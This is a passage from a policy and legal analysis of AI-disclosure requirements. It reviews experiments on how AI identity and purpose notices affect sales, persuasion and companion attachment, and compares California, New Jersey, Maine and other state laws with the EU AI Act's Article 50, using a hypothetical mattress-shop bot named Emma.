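### AI that identifies itself from the start

More recent field studies suggest that an agent that says it is an AI can do as well as a person. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent made by the company Tannenbaum writes for, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Javo introduced itself with the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo made a purchase, booking or similar commitment, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human staff.

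The result comes from a vendor with an interest in it. Javo always disclosed that it was an AI, so the trial can't show how disclosure affected sales. Javo might have sold more without the notice, since a skilled agent can match human staff even if knowing it is an AI puts some people off. Those people may also have declined to chat, which would exclude them from the comparison.

Some job applicants end an interview when they learn that the interviewer is an AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. In the interviews with Anna, 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they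 were unwilling to speak to an AI.

Knowing that the interviewer was an AI was decisive for the applicants who objected, even with a job at stake, but most did not object. When the firm offered a choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by Anna, the AI, received offers more often than those interviewed by humans (9.73% against 8.70%) and were about as likely to accept them. They found the conversation less natural but rated their overall experience similarly, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.30% against 5.98%). Disclosure can therefore also attract people, and knowing that an interviewer is an AI may affect their choices because they prefer a machine. As in the Javo trial, there was no comparison group that spoke to an AI without being told.

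Reviews of earlier experiments also suggest that people are, on average, modestly averse to AI, though this varies with the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds that responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable. It describes this resistance as fast-changing and often a product of how researchers study it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 327 studies and concludes that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

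If the FTC sued the mattress shop for not disclosing that its assistant, Emma, was a bot, it could not rely only on the 79.7% fall in purchases from Luo's experiment. It would need to compare a current chatbot's sales of a similar product with and without a notice. As the drop in sales from disclosure shrinks, businesses lose less by disclosing, but it also becomes harder to prove that hiding a bot matters to customers.

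### Persuasion when people already know

Lawmakers also hope a notice will make people more careful about what an AI tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in their survey of 1,500 British adults. Participants rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone and no information about which notice a participant had seen.

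| Notice | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | A card saying that their partner was an AI chatbot, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| AI identity and intent | The same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added, and a banner saying it was "instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

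The identity notice made almost no difference. After adjusting for participants' initial attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points and ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The notice also had little or no effect on how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Participants had to keep the notice on screen for at least 10 seconds, and nearly all remembered it, so a failure to see it does not explain the result.

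However, nearly everyone recognised the chatbot without a notice, so almost nobody learned anything new from the identity notice. Even if the 2% of the unlabelled group who did not recognise it had all believed they were talking to a person, and correcting them had erased their entire 12.6-point shift, the group's average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

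The experiment is good evidence that reminding people of what they already know does not protect them from persuasion. It provides almost no evidence about people who are fooled, the people a false-belief trigger is meant to help. It also can't show whether a notice makes people avoid a chatbot altogether, because participants had to complete two rounds before they could move on.

### Persuasion when people are fooled

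To test whether it matters to people that a message comes from an AI rather than a human when they don't know which it is, researchers have to mislead some of them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

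Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the messages moved opinions, which was 9.74 points on average. Without a label, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so the AI label could have corrected a false belief for many of them.

A small effect remains possible. The estimated advantage of the human label over the AI label was about one point, but the margin of error extended to nearly three, or almost a third of the average shift. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024. They described the AI as an expert, and a plainer label might have worked differently. Their participants also read only a single message and had no chance to form an impression of its author in conversation.

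Two experiments with live conversations reached conflicting results. In one, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They introduced the chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions.

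The word "expert" only implied a human. When participants who were told they were talking to an expert later described the conversation, 45% clearly referred to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who believed the expert was human did not change their minds significantly more than those who suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts and evidence in the chatbot's messages persuaded people.

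In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a related conspiracy theory with them. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers used delays, occasional spelling mistakes and "office hours" to make the deception convincing. They instructed the chatbot to write in the same human-like style for both groups.

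In Ballot and colleagues' final sample of 554 people, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a person. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people might find it easier to back down in front of a machine. Participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

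This is the best evidence that identity matters to people who are fooled, but Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting, and such people might change their minds more easily whoever they talked to. The excluded participants were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but those measures don't capture gullibility.

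The difference in subject may also help explain the conflict with Boissin's results. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that people had become warier of AI by the time of their experiment. If so, a notice could reduce an undisclosed bot's influence on medical matters but have little effect in an argument about college sports. Reducing that influence can also be harmful, since people in Ballot's experiment who knew what their partner was gave up less of a false belief.

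Labels have had clearer effects on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warning labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in what the images implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and learning that an AI made the image removes that evidence, whereas an argument about college sports is equally good whoever makes it. By this reasoning, identity should matter most when a speaker offers their own experience as evidence. If Emma said that a mattress had cured her back pain, the customer would have no reason to believe her after learning that she was software.

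### Telling people what an AI is trying to do

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only the notice that revealed the chatbot's purpose reduced persuasion. It stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. This notice cut the average shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. Participants who saw it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. In the chats themselves, 15.5% openly disagreed at least once, about twice the share in the other groups.

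Only 79.1% of the participants told about the chatbot's purpose remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the information reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among the people who took it in. It also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favour stronger penalties for that campaign, so campaigns have a reason not to offer such a notice voluntarily. Because the notice combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal it, the experiment can't show which part mattered most.

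Other experiments found benefits from similar warnings:

- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% across two experiments with 3,208 people.
- *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) finds that revealing a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduced its influence on beliefs and greatly reduced trust in its intentions.
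- In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had received a warning about bias found the model less persuasive.

Knowing an AI's faults or motives does not always protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner that only identified it as an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Banners warning about the flattery made people trust it slightly less, but had a limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

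*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) provides the most relevant and most discouraging evidence for a shop. In the study, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored product when a chatbot actively promoted it, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search page. Another group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products throughout. The researchers concluded that such notices appear insufficient.

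Perhaps shoppers already expect a shop to sell to them, so a general warning adds little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier advertising research in which disclosure had more effect when it gave people new information about intent. The card in their own study was also unusually specific. A notice that Emma is an AI that promotes certain mattresses might have less effect than one stating that the shop has told Emma to steer people with back pain towards the most expensive model.

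A duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose would be harder to enforce than a duty to disclose that it is an AI. Being an AI is a simple fact, but a chatbot's purpose depends on instructions that may be visible only to the operator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

### Attachment to companion chatbots

Companion apps seldom hide that they are artificial. Replika, for example, advertises "The AI companion who cares". *Beyond humanism* observes that users who know they are talking to a computer can still feel that they are talking to "someone". For some, the absence of a person is part of the appeal. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* finds that many users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, value it as a protected setting, but warns that it may also deepen their isolation.

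Users can also become dependent on a chatbot while knowing what it is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 827 companion users who widely acknowledged the risk of dependency, and another in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analyzed forum posts by Replika users and found signs of emotional dependence, along with features that may encourage it, such as the chatbot expressing intense needs of its own. Surveys and forum posts can't establish how common dependence is among all users or whether the chatbots caused it, but they show that knowing what a chatbot is does not prevent it.

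Attachment is not always harmful. *Tool or Companion?* cites studies in several countries that link it to feeling emotionally supported and less lonely. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study lasting several weeks, in which heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more reliance and loneliness for some people, while others got short-term relief or companionship.

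Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding isolated users that their chatbot companion is not human may harm them. A person with few friends usually knows that the companion is software, so the reminder may mainly draw attention to their isolation. If the chatbot is their only source of comfort, a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation could feel like a rejection.

Reminders may also be useful, because someone who knows that a companion is software can lose sight of it during hours of affectionate conversation. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites an argument that people can hold false beliefs about a chatbot's human qualities even when they know it is a chatbot, and that these beliefs can lead them to apply social rules that don't fit. For example, a user may feel guilty about leaving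 a companion that says it will be lonely. A reminder might help them end the conversation, and it would create a pause even if it taught them nothing.

Babel and colleagues want systems that look or sound human to be open about being machines in most uses. But they cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot that is open about its lack of agency can be an effective tutor or companion. A reminder may not be able to weaken the illusion enough to reduce people's dependence without also reducing their comfort.

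Neither side of the dispute has direct evidence. To test the claim, researchers would need to randomly assign which companion users get reminders, then track users' loneliness, distress and app use over several weeks, analyzing the most isolated users separately. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that people given a companion for a study may become attached to it and grieve when the study ends. Recruiting existing users would avoid creating new attachments, but researchers would still have to watch for distress caused by the reminders.

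Harm to isolated users is plausible, but its size is unknown. The benefit of only reminding users that they are talking to an AI is just as uncertain, and the experiments on persuasion give little reason to expect a large one. A reminder meant to reduce dependence might work better if it addressed the time spent with the AI or suggested contacting a friend, but that is also untested.

### Notices that people see again and again

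People often stop noticing a message they see every day. Notices that laws require every few hours could lose their effect in the same way, but experiments on AI disclosure have mostly measured its effect in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that even their notice about intent might become less effective as people got used to it, so their 6.3-point figure is best read as the effect of a first encounter with the notice.

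Keeping an identity notice on screen does not ensure that it has an effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner stayed above and below the messages for the whole conversation but did not change how persuasive the chatbot was. The basic AI banner in the sycophancy experiment was also permanent and had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot. Neither result demonstrates habituation, because that would require an initial effect that faded.

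Habituation would matter most for a notice that people find useful at first. Someone who has learned that a companion is an AI doesn't need to be told again the next day, but may need a new warning if the operator starts using the companion to sell subscriptions. If that warning looks the same as the notice they have dismissed every evening for a month, they may not read it.

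## American laws that depend on what a reasonable person would believe

Several American states require businesses to disclose that their AI is not human only if a reasonable person could or would mistake it for one. A notice is of little use to people who already know. The states differ on how likely the mistake must be and which businesses must give notice. California's 2018 bot law, the oldest in the country, depends instead on what the business intended.

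### California's bot law of 2018

The prohibition takes up one long sentence of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. Somebody breaks the law only if they:

- use a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California;
- intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication; and
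- aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Disclosure is a complete defence if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

The third element narrows the law the most. The mattress shop could name its sales bot Emma and give it a photograph of a woman, hoping that every customer takes it for an employee, and still not break the law if the bot's claims about the mattresses are true. A plaintiff could reply that identity is part of the content, because a message that begins "Hi, I'm Emma from the sales team" is itself false. But the third element would then add almost nothing to the second, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

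Intent is another obstacle. A shop may have bought its bot with a human name already filled in and never thought about the name, and a language model may make a false claim that nobody at the shop wanted. Records showing that the shop meant to hide that Emma was a bot would not prove that it meant to deceive anyone about the mattresses.

According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, legislators wrote the law partly to prevent election interference, such as Twitter bots posting fake news. That may explain why a violation requires two kinds of deception. An account that poses as a voter to spread an invented story deceives people about both its identity and the content of its message, whereas a sales bot can easily deceive them about only one.

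The law's definition of a bot also suits social media better than shops. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes a bot as an automated online account whose activity comes entirely, or almost entirely, from something other than a person. A chat that passes back and forth between software and an employee might therefore fall outside the law. An ordinary phone call probably would too, including the sales calls in Luo's experiment. Schwartz (2019) noted in a commentary for lawyers that the law largely doesn't affect public-service bots, since they are unlikely to be trying to influence a purchase or a vote.

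People deceived by a bot cannot sue under California's bot law. When the law took effect in July 2019, Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggested that regulators and plaintiffs might try the state's unfair competition law instead. A bill to amend the bot law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

### New Jersey and Maine

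A marked-up version of the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2020) shows that the bill originally had the same requirements of intent and deception as California's law. A senate committee removed them in November 2019. The final law requires notice at the outset whenever somebody uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to seek support in an election. The state has to prove only that the bot was used in this way and that the notice was missing, so even a bot that looks like a cartoon robot needs a notice. The bill's official summary still describes a ban on using bots "to deceive", although the final rule does not require deception.

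Maine's law also does not require intent to deceive. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) applies when a business uses a chatbot, or any other computer technology, to trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a human. The business must then give clear and conspicuous notice. The statute covers spoken as well as written conversation, so it applies to AI phone agents.

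Maine's wording is close to that of the *Model State Law* drafted by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. The *Model State Law* adds that a violation can occur "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled". Maine left that phrase out, but "may mislead" has much the same effect, because a practice can be capable of misleading people before it has misled anyone.

Maine's law differs most from the FTC's test on materiality. Failing to give notice in the situation the statute describes automatically violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, so in Maine it would not matter whether the mattress shop's customers cared who was advising them.

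### How likely the mistake has to be

Most of the newer laws with a reasonable-person condition cover companion chatbots or conversational AI in general. In several of the twelve states with companion laws, operators owe adults a notice only if the condition is met. The wording varies:

| Law | Condition |
|---|---|
| Maine | The bot "may mislead or deceive" a reasonable consumer |
| California, companion chatbots (SB 243) | A reasonable person "would be misled" |
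| Nebraska | A reasonable person "would be misled" |
| Idaho | Reasonable persons "would be misled" |
| Iowa | A reasonable individual "would believe" they are dealing with a human |
| Oregon | A reasonable person "would believe" they are dealing with a natural person |
| California, customer service (AB 1609) | A reasonable person "is likely to be misled" |

An amended version of Hawaii's bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *SB3001* (2026), had a similar condition, and the governor signed the act in July 2026.

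These differences could decide a case. Suppose 15% of a chatbot's users think it is human. In Maine, the attorney general could argue that this is enough to show the bot "may mislead" a reasonable consumer. An operator in Nebraska could answer that a reasonable person "would" not be misled, because 85% of users were not. The state might reply that consumer law already treats misleading a significant minority as enough, but the FTC's test covers practices that are "likely to mislead", which is easier to meet than "would".

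"Misled" may also require more than a false belief. If a user assumes without encouragement that a plain text box connects them to a person, the operator could argue that it did nothing to mislead them. The wording that Iowa and the Oregon Legislature chose requires only the belief.

The Iowa Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* lets an operator choose between a notice that stays on screen and one that appears after every three hours of continuous conversation. The second option includes a notice at the start for children, but not for adults. Read literally, the law lets an operator leave an adult believing for almost three hours that they are talking to a human, and never correct the belief if they log off sooner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a federal bill from June, offers the same choice.

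The best-known companion apps may seldom meet this condition. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion has been told what it is before the first message, and surveys of companion users suggest that many become attached to software they know is not human. The general disclosure rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would then have little to do with attachment, one of the main worries about these products. It would matter more for a companion that claimed to be a real person, or one that users found outside an app store. Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaced California's companion rules for children but left this general rule unchanged.

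### Exemptions for shops, games and business tools

A bot that everyone mistakes for a human can still be exempt from these laws because of its use or the product it is part of. Tobey and colleagues found that every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, research or technical help. It also exempts smart speakers that neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotion, and video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm.

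California's SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service. A shop may lose that exemption if its sales assistant, Emma, remembers a customer's divorce and asks each week how they are sleeping. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that companies run a material risk of coming under the law if they encourage customers to have ongoing conversations with AI assistants. ZwillGen, another law firm, noted that even the exemptions for games and speakers apply only if the system avoids emotional or sensitive subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about which general-purpose products the law covers.

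Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa have broader laws that cover publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it forms a relationship with the user. But these laws have many exemptions. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) lists nine. All three states exempt customer service bots, though in different words, so Emma's human face would not trigger a notice under any of these acts.

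Two of the exemptions could cover bots that people are especially likely to mistake for humans. One is for systems designed to give answers on "a narrow and discrete topic". A language tutor that claimed to be a retired teacher in Lyon might qualify if French counts as a narrow enough topic. The other, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and Idaho's act, is for a feature within another application that is not itself a conversational AI service. A dating site might argue that its fake members are such a feature, since the site's main purpose is to connect real people. Unlike many shop customers, dating-site users have little reason to expect a bot. The exemptions therefore don't depend on how likely people are to mistake a bot for a human, though the general law on deceptive practices would still apply to the dating site, as it did to JDI.

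### California's law on customer service

From January 2027, California will have a reasonable-person rule for some of the bots that SB 243 exempts. The new act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. They must disclose that their customer service chatbots are not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The notice must appear in the medium of the conversation, so a line on a website would not be enough for a phone call.

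The act also bans these businesses from representing that a chatbot is a human. This ban has no reasonable-person condition, and the act has no provision excusing a violation if the business gives notice. A prosecutor might argue that a photograph of a woman beside Emma's messages represents that Emma is human. If a court agreed, a large retailer would have to remove the photograph even if every customer recognised that Emma was a bot.

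Disclosure is a small part of the act, which mainly aims to help customers reach a person. A large business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes of a request, or offer a specific appointment within one business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis that chatbots had become common and "everybody hates them". It cited a company's survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than deal with an AI immediately. That suggests people with a problem to solve care whether they are dealing with a human, although stated preferences may not predict behaviour. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most job applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer.

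The committee also cited a forecast that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for about a quarter of organisations by 2027. A business could use the same forecast to argue that reasonable people now expect a bot. The June version of the bill applied only if a reasonable person "would be misled". The later change to "is likely to be misled" brought the bill closer to the FTC's wording and probably made that argument harder to win.

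The act exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' health care communications, certain regulated utility services and lines reserved for dealings between businesses. In an August letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Business Software Alliance had opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to one another.

### Who can sue and for how much

| Law | In force | Who can sue | Penalty or damages |
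|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 bot law | July 2019 | No private right to sue under the law itself | None stated in the prohibition |
| New Jersey | July 2020 | The state | $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second, then $10,000 each |
| Maine | September 2025 | The attorney general | Set by the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
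| Oregon | January 2027 | Users with a measurable loss | Damages and court orders |
| California, AB 1609 | January 2027 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 for a first violation, then up to $10,000 each |
| Nebraska | July 2027 | The attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, plus actual damages |
| Idaho and Iowa | July 2027 | The attorney general | $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater |

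A private plaintiff under SB 243 must show an injury as well as a missing notice. A user who paid for months of conversation with what they thought was a person has lost money, but one who only felt foolish on learning the truth might struggle to persuade a court that this was an injury. Oregon requires the user to have suffered an "ascertainable loss", according to Wiley Connect. Public prosecutors don't need an injured customer, but they have limited staff and many other laws to enforce.

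The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If each conversation is a separate violation, a large California retailer that failed to give notice in 1,000 chats could owe almost $10 million under AB 1609. In Idaho or Iowa, an operator would reach the $500,000 cap after 500 violations, so one that failed to notify 100,000 people would pay $5 per person, unless the attorney general could prove greater actual damages.

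No court appears to have interpreted the reasonable-person condition in any of these laws. The 2026 guides by Wiley Connect and by Tobey and colleagues cite no decision on it. Maine's law has been in force only since September 2025, SB 243 since January 2026 and Hawaii's act since the summer of 2026, and the others take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues mention lawsuits over chatbots, but these allege self-harm, violence and emotional dependency. For now, lawyers have to predict what the condition means from older cases about advertisements.

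### One chatbot under three laws

Suppose the mattress shop sells to customers in New Jersey, Maine and California. Emma has a human name and a photograph, gives sound advice and never mentions that it is an AI. The table compares the likely results under the first three statutes, first on these facts and then with one feature changed at a time.

| What the shop does | New Jersey | Maine | California's 2018 law |
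|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the name and photograph, with accurate advice | Violation | Probably a violation | Probably no violation |
| Uses a drawing of a robot and the name MattressBot | Violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
| Has Emma say it has slept on the mattress for two years | Violation | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| Has Emma phone customers in a human-sounding voice | Probably not covered | Probably a violation | Probably not covered |

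The bot's appearance makes no difference in New Jersey, because the shop is selling merchandise and gave no notice, but in Maine it decides the outcome. There, the shop could probably comply by either adding a notice or no longer making Emma look like a person.

The lie about sleeping on the mattress matters most in California. It misleads customers about the product as well as about who is speaking, so it can meet the law's requirement of deception about content. The state would still have to prove that the shop intended to deceive. If the language model made up the story by itself, the shop might escape liability under California's 2018 law but still violate Maine's.

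The size of the shop would not matter under any of these three laws, but under AB 1609 it would determine whether the shop had a duty at all. From January, a chain with revenue of $600 million would probably have to label Emma in California, while a chain with revenue of $400 million using the same software would not.

### Arguments for and against the condition

A reasonable-person condition spares people notices they don't need. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's survey, almost everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot, and labelling it made almost no difference. This is a stronger argument against repeated reminders than against one line at the top of a chat window, which takes a second or two to read. A legislature concerned that notices interrupt people or upset isolated users could drop the reminders and keep the opening line.

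The condition in Maine's law also gives designers a reason to make machines hard to mistake for anything else, as Walsh wanted. A business in Maine can avoid the duty to give notice by giving its bot a robot's name and a plainly synthetic voice, whereas one in New Jersey has to give notice however obvious the bot is.

Supporters can also argue that the standard is familiar, since courts have applied a reasonable consumer test to advertising for decades and there are established ways to survey what people believe. A general standard can also adapt to new technology, whereas California's 2018 definition of a bot as an "online account" is already a poor fit for AI phone agents.

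But a business has to decide whether to give notice before any court has judged its bot. An advertiser can study a finished commercial, whereas a chatbot's words change with every conversation. The chatbot's supplier may also replace the model overnight, and customers' expectations shift as they meet more bots elsewhere. An assistant that needed no notice in March might need one in June without the business realizing it.

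The business also decides for itself whether a reasonable person would mistake its bot for a human. It holds the chat logs and can test the interface, but it has little reason to look for evidence that customers are mistaken, since that evidence would create a duty to disclose and could help a prosecutor. If customers are fooled and would leave if they knew, the business gains the most from hiding the bot, so it has the strongest motive to conclude that a reasonable person would recognize it.

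Cautious companies may give notice every time, because a notice costs little and, under most of these laws, removes the need to predict what a court would think. The reasonable-person condition then mostly benefits companies that risk giving no notice, and a regulator may need a survey as careful as the one used against Telebrands to catch them.

Legislatures could keep the reasonable-person test but reduce the guesswork by listing features that always require a notice, such as a photograph of a person or a claim to personal experience. Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa already do something similar in their rules for minors, which list kinds of statement that would lead a reasonable person to think an AI was human. Iowa's attorney general must also adopt rules to administer its act.

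## The European rule and its exception for obvious AI

Maine must show that a bot may mislead a reasonable consumer before it can penalise a business for giving no notice. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, instead makes disclosure the default. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Ordinary businesses are exempt only if this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the full clause, which appears in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the circumstances and context of use also count.

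Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that gives no notice has to "assess and demonstrate" that the interaction is obviously artificial. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a provider in Europe should therefore lose, whereas a business in Maine should win. A European regulator also doesn't have to prove that the provider meant to deceive anyone, or that customers would have acted differently if they had known they were dealing with an AI.

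The act has a separate exception for AI authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime, such as an undercover AI agent in an online investigation. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs a notice.

### The status of the guidelines

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved the content of the guidelines but did not formally adopt them. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that formal adoption would follow once all the translations were ready, and that the guidelines would apply only from then. Article 50 itself took effect less than two weeks after the approval. The guidelines have probably been formally adopted since. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and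 offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, but gives no date of formal adoption.

The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. They are still likely to matter in practice. A lawyer at Bird & Bird, writing about the May draft for Conventus Law (2026), expected that national regulators would follow them closely and have to justify any departure.

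### Which conversations count

Article 50(1) covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". On the Commission's reading, the system must be able to take in what somebody writes, says or does and respond in context. One message and one reply are enough, the exchange can be by email, and the AI can start it. The rule doesn't cover traditional out-of-office replies, which aren't AI, or spam filters, recommender systems and translation tools, which are AI but don't hold an exchange with anyone.

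An employee who uses AI to help draft replies is still the person the customer is dealing with, so the customer needs no notice. But a company isn't exempt just because somebody is available to check the messages. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the AI replies need a notice unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe argue in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that copying and pasting the AI's suggestions would not be enough. The European rule is stricter here than California's 2018 bot law, which may not cover such mixed chats.

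If the mattress shop builds its assistant, Emma, in-house, the shop is the provider and is responsible for the notice. If it buys Emma from a supplier and uses it as sold, the supplier is responsible. The shop also becomes a provider if it modifies the system, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name. The Commission's examples leave it unclear whether the shop would become a provider just by giving a purchased bot the name Emma and a photograph.

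### AI agents

The Commission also applies Article 50(1) to AI agents that can deal with people while carrying out a task, and its first example is making bookings. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the Bouchon Racine call had gone to a restaurant in Dublin, the person answering should have learned both without asking. That would partly address the complaint that restaurants know nothing about guests who book through AI, but it would be less welcome to a celebrity who wanted to book anonymously.

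A company that sells an agent often can't predict whom the agent will contact. When it can't, it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The duty extends to agents that reach people through a chain of other agents. It doesn't apply to background exchanges between machines that no person is meant to see, though Walsh's proposal covered those too. Agents should also remind their own users that they are AI at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

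Parts of this go beyond the act. Stibbe's lawyers point out that the act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents "capable" of it. The Bird & Bird analysis made a similar objection to the draft, noting that the act never uses the word "agent". The duty to name the client seems to have even less legal basis, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty is also absent from the agent rules in the European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May. A provider whose agent said it was an AI but did not name its client would have a good argument in court.

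### How the Commission tests obviousness

To decide whether it is obvious that a system is an AI, a provider first has to identify the system's audience, which includes the people it is meant for and anyone else reasonably likely to encounter it. The provider then asks how well-informed, observant and circumspect the average member of that audience is. The expected level is lower if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and higher if it includes only professionals. Digital literacy, culture and language also matter.

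The provider then has to consider whether this average person would realise that the system is an AI. Visible machinery or a robotic voice makes this more obvious, while a human profile picture, a natural voice or an ability to personalise the conversation makes it less obvious.

The Commission wants regulators to read the exception narrowly, because the exception takes away people's right to a notice. The Commission limits it to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is an AI, because people increasingly struggle to tell. It also warns that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one. On this reading, a provider can't justify leaving out the notice just by arguing that customers now expect bots.

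| AI system | Does it need a notice? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant open only to professional developers | No | They don't expect a human and easily recognise AI suggestions |
| Internal assistant for trained staff | No | They know they are using AI |
| Diagnostic aid for trained health professionals only | No | Only trained specialists use it |
| AI in a home appliance | No | It only helps to run the appliance |
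| Character in a single-player game | No | Nobody else can take part, and the AI is obvious to all users |
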